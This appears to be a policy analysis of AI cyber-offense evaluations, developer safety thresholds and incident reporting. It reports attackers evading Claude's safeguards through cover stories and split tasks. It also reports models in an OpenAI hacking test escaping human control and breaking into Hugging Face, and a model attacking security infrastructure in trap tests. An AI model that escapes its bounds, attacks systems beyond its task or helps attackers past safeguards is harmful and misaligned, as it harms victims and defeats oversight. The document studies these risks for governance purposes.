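A hacking puzzle contains a flaw that somebody planted or already knows about. The model can search on the basis that a solution exists and can detect when it has found it. These limits were known before the campaigns. In February 2025, Ghanem, who works on cyber ranges at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), wrote in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that such puzzles were unrealistic and too simple, and that they represented defenders' monitoring poorly.

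The tests' biggest omission was probably human correction of the model's mistakes. Suppose an intrusion has five independent stages and a model has a 65 percent chance of completing each one, which is the share of Irregular's challenges that Opus 4 solved. The model would complete the whole intrusion about 12 percent of the time (0.65⁵). If a person corrected enough of its mistakes to raise the chance at each stage to 90 percent, it would complete the whole intrusion about 59 percent of the time.

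Even the 12 percent might be enough for an attacker. A tester who saw seven failures in eight attempts would reasonably report that the model could not run an operation by itself, because developers want to know what a model can do reliably. Someone who tried the same model on 30 organisations would expect to get into three or four of them. The similarity to the spies' actual result is a coincidence, because real stages are not independent and a puzzle score is not the chance of beating a company's defences. Even so, a model that usually fails can still be useful to attackers, because they can ignore the failures.

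Attackers can also look for an easy target, as the extortionist did. Testing a model on one fixed network does not measure the chance of finding a weak one among thousands.

The tests also did not use the spies' attack framework, which Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic could have tested Claude in similar software, but it is unclear how closely its cyber harness resembled the spies' framework.

Test results also depend on how much time and money testers spend. AISI gave one later Claude model up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) for each attempt at a cyber range, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit. A state that spends weeks on an operation can pay for more tokens than most testers can. Anthropic gave models ten attempts at each puzzle for a similar reason, arguing that this better captured how a motivated attacker behaves.

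Other omissions made the tests too easy. AISI noted that its ranges started with the attacker already inside the network and had no active defenders or penalty for setting off alarms. The spies had to get into the network first and faced whatever defences the owners had. A model could therefore do well on a range and badly against a real company, or the reverse. In July 2026, models taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests escaped human control and broke into the live systems of another company, Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026).

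The tests could have shown, and to some extent did show, that Claude had most of the skills the campaigns required. But to predict the espionage campaign, testers would have had to run Claude with a purpose-built framework and a competent operator against many targets, and treat a success rate of one in eight as a serious result.

### An AI-run extortion in the laboratory

In August 2025, the month Anthropic disclosed the extortion campaign, engineers at New York University published *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025), a study of ransomware run by an AI. They built a program that contained instructions for a language model instead of finished attack code. The model wrote the code during the attack, checked whether it had worked and tried again if it hadn't. After launch, the program led the model through four phases without human intervention: surveying the machine, finding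 sensitive files, attacking them and writing a ransom note.

The researchers used two OpenAI models that anyone can download, one about six times the size of the other. At the time, downloadable models were six to ten months behind the best models in AISI's cyber tests. The targets were a home computer, a company server and an industrial controller. For each target, the researchers prepared ten sets of 200 to 500 files, with ten sensitive files in each set.

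Both models catalogued almost all the files. The larger model recognised 69 percent of the sensitive ones and the smaller model 63 percent, but on the industrial controller neither recognised as many as half. Many of that machine's important files were settings that it needed to run safely, which are harder to recognise than a list of passwords. (The paper also gives much higher success rates for this task. They are hard to reconcile with its statement that success meant finding all ten files.)

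The model then had to choose whether to steal, encrypt or destroy the files, and it almost always made the choice the researchers thought right for that machine. Stealing files from the home computer worked in 50 to 70 percent of runs, depending on the model. Encryption on the server worked in 80 to 90 percent, and destruction on the controller in 90 to 100 percent. Both models wrote a usable ransom note every time. The smaller model was less reliable than these rates suggest, because it implemented the encryption correctly in only one of the eight runs where it encrypted files.

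The larger model often refused to read out sensitive files and succeeded at that task in only 10 to 40 percent of runs, but its refusals did little to stop the attack. In one run on the company server, it refused to open the files and then wrote the code that encrypted nine of them. Raz and colleagues worded each task as a routine request and never showed the model the whole plan, much as the spies did with Claude, but they used no special trick to defeat its safeguards.

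The attack that Raz and colleagues describe as end-to-end began on a machine that the attacker had already infected. They left out breaking in, gaining extra privileges, moving to other machines, evading security software and negotiating with the victim. Their program also fixed the order of the phases, so the model was less independent than the phrase "without human involvement" implies.

The study therefore covers only the later part of an extortion, on one machine at a time. That part is still worth testing because hacking puzzles mostly leave it out. A model looking for a flag doesn't have to work out which of 500 files would embarrass or cripple the owner. Raz and colleagues showed that fairly weak models could often do this in 2025, for about $0.70 a run at OpenAI's prices for GPT-5. This makes Anthropic's account of how Claude chose data and wrote ransom notes more believable, but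 it doesn't show how much the extortionist helped Claude with the intrusions.

### OpenAI's puzzle scores and its first High model

OpenAI reported that its models' scores on capture-the-flag puzzles rose from 27 percent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The two campaigns became public in the same two months. Some of the increase may be because GPT-5 was a general model, while OpenAI had specialised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for programming. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of puzzles and the set-up. For example, GPT-5 finished 25th in one of the hardest hacking competitions of 2025, ahead of 93 percent of the human competitors, despite scoring only 27 percent on OpenAI's puzzles.

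OpenAI could not tell from either score whether a model had reached High, because the *Preparedness Framework* defines that threshold in words and sets no pass mark. In December, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High. In February 2026, it deployed the first model it treated as High. The model may not have reached the threshold, but the safeguards applied either way.

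OpenAI evidently did not treat GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as High in November 2025, despite its puzzle score of 76 percent. Yet the espionage campaign, which used a slightly earlier Claude model, was a close case for the same threshold. Even with that score, OpenAI's model may have been worse than Claude at running intrusions. But a developer that looks mainly at the model will also tend to rate it lower than someone who looks at what a capable group can do with it.

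### The evidence that Astra was Critical

By August 2026, OpenAI had rated several models High, including GPT-5.6 Sol. It had been unable to rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and on 1 September it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was its first to reach that level. OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with added safeguards that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

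*Path to Astra* deals mainly with finding flaws and writing exploits for them. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing working exploits for known flaws. The model might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol and used less text. During this testing, it discovered two zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, and used them in an attack.

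Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. One took control of a computer when the browser opened a file, and the other gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

These results fit the zero-day criterion, which is enough by itself to reach the Critical threshold. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes no test in which the model surveyed an organisation, broke in, moved through its network and took something. There was almost no published evidence that the model met the threshold's other criterion, carrying out a novel strategy from beginning to end with only a high-level goal.

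Even for zero-days, OpenAI's published examples are narrower than its definition, which requires exploits of every severity in "many" hardened critical systems. The company named one browser component and described tests on one browser and one operating system. It also paraphrased the framework's phrase "without human intervention", saying in September that Astra could work "without a person guiding each step". A model could meet the second wording even if a person approved several steps, so the earlier uncertainty about approval points also applies at the Critical level.

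Irregular also tested Astra and concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that attackers could use the model to do meaningful damage to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The apparent disagreement with OpenAI, whose Critical threshold is about hardened targets, may just be a difference in vocabulary, since a browser can be hardened without being "fully" hardened, and neither company says what separates the two.

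Irregular's scores also show that, by then, short challenges revealed little about how much models differed in their ability to attack a network. On its simulated network attacks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 94 percent. On evading detection, they scored 52 and 51 percent.

### From weakly defended networks to Zero Energy

No model completed The Last Ones, an AISI cyber range, until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in April 2026. The range is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI concluded that the model could autonomously attack at least small, vulnerable organisations once it had access to their networks.

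The models still failed in many of their attempts. In results reported in May, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts.

The spies used Claude to break into real organisations in 2025, at least seven months before any model finished The Last Ones alone. A model with help from people and a framework could apparently take part in serious attacks well before it could pass this test, so such ranges may not give early warning.

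On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved a much harder range, Zero Energy. It described the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and in a technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research areas. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. AISI did not plant a way in. The models started without any passwords and were told only to gain administrative control of the research systems.

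*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed the test attack in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its runs that finished. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Sol had scored only six points below GPT-6 Astra on Irregular's network challenges, so results on those shorter tasks gave little indication of how much the two models would differ on this attack.

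The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI switched off their safeguards against hacking, so the results measure the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. Automated security software was running, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further caveats from the technical report: an important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. Unlike most organisations' networks, the simulated one was also small and had no real users or cloud services.

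AISI also set up the network incorrectly, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Zero Energy is therefore weaker evidence about whether models can get into a network than about whether they can take control of one.

| | People's role during the attack | Starting point | Defenders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign (2025) | Approvals and some corrections | Outside the organisation | Real, quality unknown | Up to 4 of about 30 targets |
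| *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) | None | Already on the machine | None responding | 50 to 100% of runs for the final attack on the files |
| The Last Ones (May 2026) | None | Already in the network | None active | 6 of 10 for Mythos Preview |
| Zero Energy (December 2026) | None | Network access, no passwords, extra reach by mistake | Automated software only | 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra |

AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models were Critical. The results fill much of the gap in the evidence from September, because the models worked from a single goal against a network with serious protection. According to AISI, the models also formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. There is a reasonable case that this was a "novel strategy", a condition that neither 2025 campaign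 met.

The test still left out parts of a complete espionage or extortion operation. The models stopped once they had obtained a password record for the research area's main administrator account. They did not have to find valuable data, get it out unnoticed or decide what to do with it. Claude had worked most independently in those stages of the espionage campaign, so they may not be the hardest for an AI, but they would have given attentive defenders more time to notice the intrusion.

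AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. It noted that human steering or better software around the model could improve the results, and the spies had both in 2025.

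## What the campaigns imply for thresholds applied before release

No developer appears to have changed a cyber threshold because of the 2025 campaigns. The known damage was far below what the frameworks call severe, and people helped to run both attacks, so a company could reasonably have left its model's classification unchanged. People disagree about whether this is a fault in the thresholds. Some would rely on account bans and monitoring to handle campaigns of this size. Others would require safeguards earlier, judge models by how much they help attackers instead of how independently they work, or review a model's classification after someone misuses it in a real attack. A company could combine several of these approaches.

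### Leaving campaigns of this size to bans and monitoring

Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve their safety frameworks for the worst outcomes. Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks and deals with other concerns partly through its Usage Policy, the rules its customers must follow. OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would move persuasion out of the framework and handle it through product rules, such as limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI could treat medium-sized hacking campaigns the same way.

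The best argument for doing so is that strong safeguards are burdensome, so a company can only apply them to models that need them. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and warned that the new safety checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. If every model that could help a criminal extort 17 organisations needed such checks, most leading models since 2025 would probably need them. Companies could then no longer use the threshold to identify which models deserve special care, and defenders would have a harder time using most leading models.

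The number of attackers a company can tolerate missing also matters. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman noted that OpenAI might use its record of past jailbreaks (successful ways around a model's safeguards) as evidence that new safeguards work. He objected that this record is weak evidence of how the safeguards would hold up against a sophisticated team that keeps attacking a new model. He thought the approach might make sense only if the danger came from something like a hundred teams and the company could tolerate a few getting through. Extortion fits that description fairly well, because one extortionist who gets past the safeguards does terrible harm to the victims but does not cause a catastrophe. One team that can shut down a power grid might cause one.

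The main objection to relying on monitoring after release is that somebody has to be hacked first. Anthropic's monitoring caught both 2025 campaigns only after the attackers had got into victims' networks. Anthropic took up to two weeks to detect the espionage campaign, whereas in late 2026 the FBI described intrusions that took under three hours. An agent that succeeded every three hours could get into 112 organisations in two weeks.

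Monitoring can be much faster. In August 2026, OpenAI said it aimed to alert its staff within 30 minutes of its systems flagging concerning activity in its own research. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. But OpenAI knows what its research models are supposed to be doing, whereas it is harder to tell whether a customer is a criminal or a hired security tester. Monitoring also does nothing about a model that attackers run on their own machines, because there is no account to ban.

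### Requiring safeguards earlier

Stein-Perlman's main complaint about OpenAI's High threshold was the word "automating". He wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it "would be scary" if AI massively boosted human attackers before it could automate attacks, and the extortion campaign is close to that scenario.

He also argued that OpenAI expected too little of its tests. A test shows the least a model can do, but a company deciding on safeguards needs to estimate the most attackers could do with it. He wanted developers to add a safety buffer to allow for better software and better ways of drawing out a model's abilities. A buffer would also reduce the need to rush all testing before a release, since a model well below the threshold would probably stay below it for a while.

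The espionage campaign shows what a buffer is for. With an attack framework and human help, the spies got more out of Claude than testers had expected from a slightly newer model. But nobody knows how large the buffer should be. Anthropic's original policy had a sixfold buffer, measured in computing power, but the company dropped it in 2024, explaining that its techniques couldn't produce confident predictions about buffers.

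A company can avoid choosing a number by acting whenever it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI did this with Astra in August 2026, more than three weeks before concluding that the model was Critical. Anthropic has done something similar for the risk that models sabotage the people they work for. It committed to writing a report on this risk for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. By February 2026, after making this commitment, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult and subjective to rule out that its models had crossed that threshold.

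Another option is a lower threshold with lighter duties. Google now has one for weapons of mass destruction but not for cyberattacks, and says it may add more. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a blog post by a member of the AI governance research group GovAI writing in a personal capacity, calls this good practice and urges other companies to consider it. A cyber version could cover models that let one person attack many organisations without causing severe harm. Both 2025 campaigns would be strong candidates for that threshold.

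The same blog post criticizes Google for not explaining how "significant" harm differs from "severe" harm. The distinction would be particularly hard to make for hacking, because the damage can build up over many small attacks.

Applying safeguards earlier helps only if they work, and in 2025 attackers used cover stories to get past Claude's. Refusals have improved since then. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model that usually refuses is still only a modest obstacle to an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried eight times would have a 51 percent chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards behind the refusals.

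Safeguards that connect related activity would have been more useful against the spies, who split their work into innocent-looking jobs and spread it over many accounts. OpenAI says that for Astra it improved how its safeguards use context from several conversations, and that it looks at more context when monitoring high-risk users. The case for an earlier threshold therefore depends a lot on what the threshold requires, because the spies might have written a better cover story if it had only required Claude to refuse more often.

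### Measuring uplift instead of autonomy

The argument over approval points matters much less under a threshold based on uplift, like Google's current one. An extortionist who steers the AI all day counts as much as a spy who occasionally types "Yes, continue" if the model increases the damage each can do by the same amount.

Autonomy is still one way for a model to provide uplift. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports OpenAI's warning that models able to work by themselves for longer enable brute-force attacks, in which the attacker keeps trying until something works. It adds that the models could significantly increase the number of people able to carry out attacks. A model could increase that number with almost no autonomy, by explaining each step to a beginner, and a threshold that covers only automation would miss this.

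Uplift is much harder to observe than autonomy, though. An evaluator can test autonomy by putting a model in a practice network and seeing how far it gets alone. Testing uplift also requires people who attempt the same attack without the model, a comparison that real attacks don't provide. The result depends on who those people are. A model might help beginners a great deal and experts very little, or the reverse if only experts can build the software to run it.

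The evaluator also has to choose a baseline for measuring uplift. Google uses a world without generative AI. Suppose a hacker can break into one organisation a month without AI, eight with last year's models, and ten with a new one. The new model provides a tenfold uplift over Google's baseline and a 25 percent uplift over last year's models. The larger figure is better for judging how dangerous AI has made the hacker, and the smaller one for judging what this release adds.

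In practice, Google uses both, since it can take competitors' models into account when deciding on a release. A model far above the threshold could therefore be acceptable to release because similar models were already available, and each company could use the others as an excuse. OpenAI has tried to limit this problem. It may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but it has promised to confirm first that the risk has really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and to stay more protective than the competitor.

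Measuring uplift instead of autonomy would not necessarily have changed the outcome in 2025, because Google's threshold also requires the added harm to be severe. When Google dropped its autonomy level, it changed both how it measures a model's contribution and how much harm it tolerates, which are separate choices.

### Letting incidents reopen a classification

Google acknowledges that other people may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's dangerous abilities than the company puts into assessing them. The spies put that kind of effort into Claude. If tests show only the least a model can do, an attack that goes beyond the test results should raise the estimate of the model's abilities.

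Developers already base some thresholds for AI research on how models have actually been used and what resulted. One of Google's thresholds covers a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development" well beyond historical rates. Anthropic lists "capability or usage" thresholds, and its threshold for automated research can be met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause.

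Google treats AI research differently because it doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into that research than it does, so its own experience is a good guide to what its models can do. In hacking, the attackers often put in the most effort, so the equivalent evidence is in the logs of their attacks.

A fairly simple rule based on this evidence could require a company to retest its model after confirming that someone had used it to break into several organisations. The company would have to test the model with software like the attackers', decide again whether it crossed a threshold, and publish the decision by a deadline. The attack alone would not prove that the model crossed a threshold, because people may have done the difficult parts, but the company could no longer rely on its original tests.

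The existing frameworks have parts of such a rule:

- **OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.** When OpenAI published the 2025 version, it promised to reassess safeguards if new evidence emerged. That is a weaker promise than reassessing whether a model is High.
- **OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.** Risk assessments can use investigations of incidents. For models covered by European law, a serious incident can require a new risk assessment and an updated report. OpenAI also considers incidents elsewhere in the industry when it reviews this framework each year, so it could take an attack that used Claude into account.
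- **Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*.** Google may update its risk assessments and safety cases after an incident. But it prepares a safety case only for a model that has reached a critical level, so there would be none to revise if attackers misused a model that Google had placed below it. Google does say it will review monitoring after release "as appropriate".
- **Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.** Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. A new model can require an extra analysis between reports, but the policy has no such requirement for misuse of an existing one. Cyberattacks are not among the threats that every report must cover.

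None of these forces a company to reconsider a model's cyber classification after a confirmed attack.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident gives some idea of what a good review could look like. The company took the hardest tasks from the hacking test that its models had escaped and turned them into traps, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never tried. The company also tested its existing safeguards retrospectively and concluded that the ones it used for customers would have prevented the incident.

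Anthropic could have done something similar in 2025 by rebuilding the spies' attack framework and running each new Claude model in it. Nobody had told OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face, whereas the spies wanted Claude to break in. But both incidents revealed situations that the ordinary tests had left out, and a developer can turn such situations into new tests.

An incident review comes too late for the first victims. It could also discourage companies from looking carefully for attacks or confirming them promptly, if a confirmed attack brought expensive new duties. A company with poor monitoring, or one whose models anyone can download, would have few confirmed incidents and might appear safer than one that searched carefully.

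The obvious remedy is to require every developer with a comparable model to do the review, whichever company's model the attackers used. This also makes practical sense because attackers can switch models. But someone outside the companies would have to decide which incidents require a review and which models are comparable.

### What incident-reporting laws require

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by losing control of a model or by someone stealing or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get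 around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

The two 2025 campaigns probably would not have qualified even if the law had been in force, because the known harm was too small. Claude did give the spies false results, but they were its users, not its developer.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Guru and colleagues wrote that the spies had compromised critical infrastructure, but secretly copying data from a system is different from disrupting it. If the campaign caused no other serious harm, it might not count as a serious incident.

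These laws therefore provide little of the early evidence that an incident review would need. They mostly cover harm that is already serious, whereas the 2025 campaigns were useful warnings because the harm was still limited. The developer is also the first to decide whether an event is reportable. OpenAI, for example, investigates possible incidents under its own response plan and then analyses whether the law requires a report.

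In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI calls for governments to do more and proposes using lessons from cybersecurity incidents involving agents to strengthen monitoring, security and incident response. The paper cites the break-in at Hugging Face as evidence that the industry needs stronger standards.

### What developers changed

Anthropic responded to both campaigns mainly by improving detection. After the extortion campaign, it banned the accounts, built an automated tool to screen for that kind of activity and introduced a new detection method. After the espionage campaign, it improved its screening for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early.

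Anthropic seems to have caught the spies much sooner than the extortionist, perhaps partly because its detection had improved. The spies' rapid requests may also have made them easier to notice.

Anthropic studied its attackers closely and got better at finding them, but it still has no cyber threshold. It did not change its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between May 2025 and February 2026, when it rewrote the whole document. Anthropic explained the rewrite mainly as a response to a collective action problem, in which the least careful companies would set the pace if a careful one paused while its competitors carried on. Neither campaign appears among the reasons Anthropic lists for its updates up to May 2026, or in the summary of the July changes.

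OpenAI made its main change in December 2025, when it began planning as though each new model could reach the High capability level. It cited its models' rising scores on hacking puzzles as the reason and did not mention the campaigns. But it also wrote that "cyber misuse may be viable from any frontier model in the industry", a conclusion that Anthropic's disclosures would have supported.

OpenAI had also taken this approach before. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, the company described how it would strengthen safeguards and expand testing, according to its own account a year later. It could well have done the same for hacking even if the espionage campaign had never happened.

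Planning for High addresses much of Stein-Perlman's complaint, because OpenAI no longer has to establish that a model is "automating" attacks before preparing safeguards. To reduce the burden on defenders, OpenAI announced a programme that would give vetted security professionals access to stronger capabilities than other users get. However, because the precaution applies to every new model, it can't be used to identify the most dangerous ones.

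In August 2026, OpenAI promised to revise the *Preparedness Framework*, taking a broader approach that would bring together its safeguards for training and release. It cited the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities, not the 2025 campaigns. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company was already rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023. It stressed to Axios that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in.

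No new version appears to have come out by early December 2026. In September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. These include writing safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards at each stage from research to release and included a section on incident response and disclosure.

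Most of the changes OpenAI has announced are about keeping its own models under control during training and testing. A revised framework could include all of them without making clear how many human approvals an attack can involve and still count as "automated".
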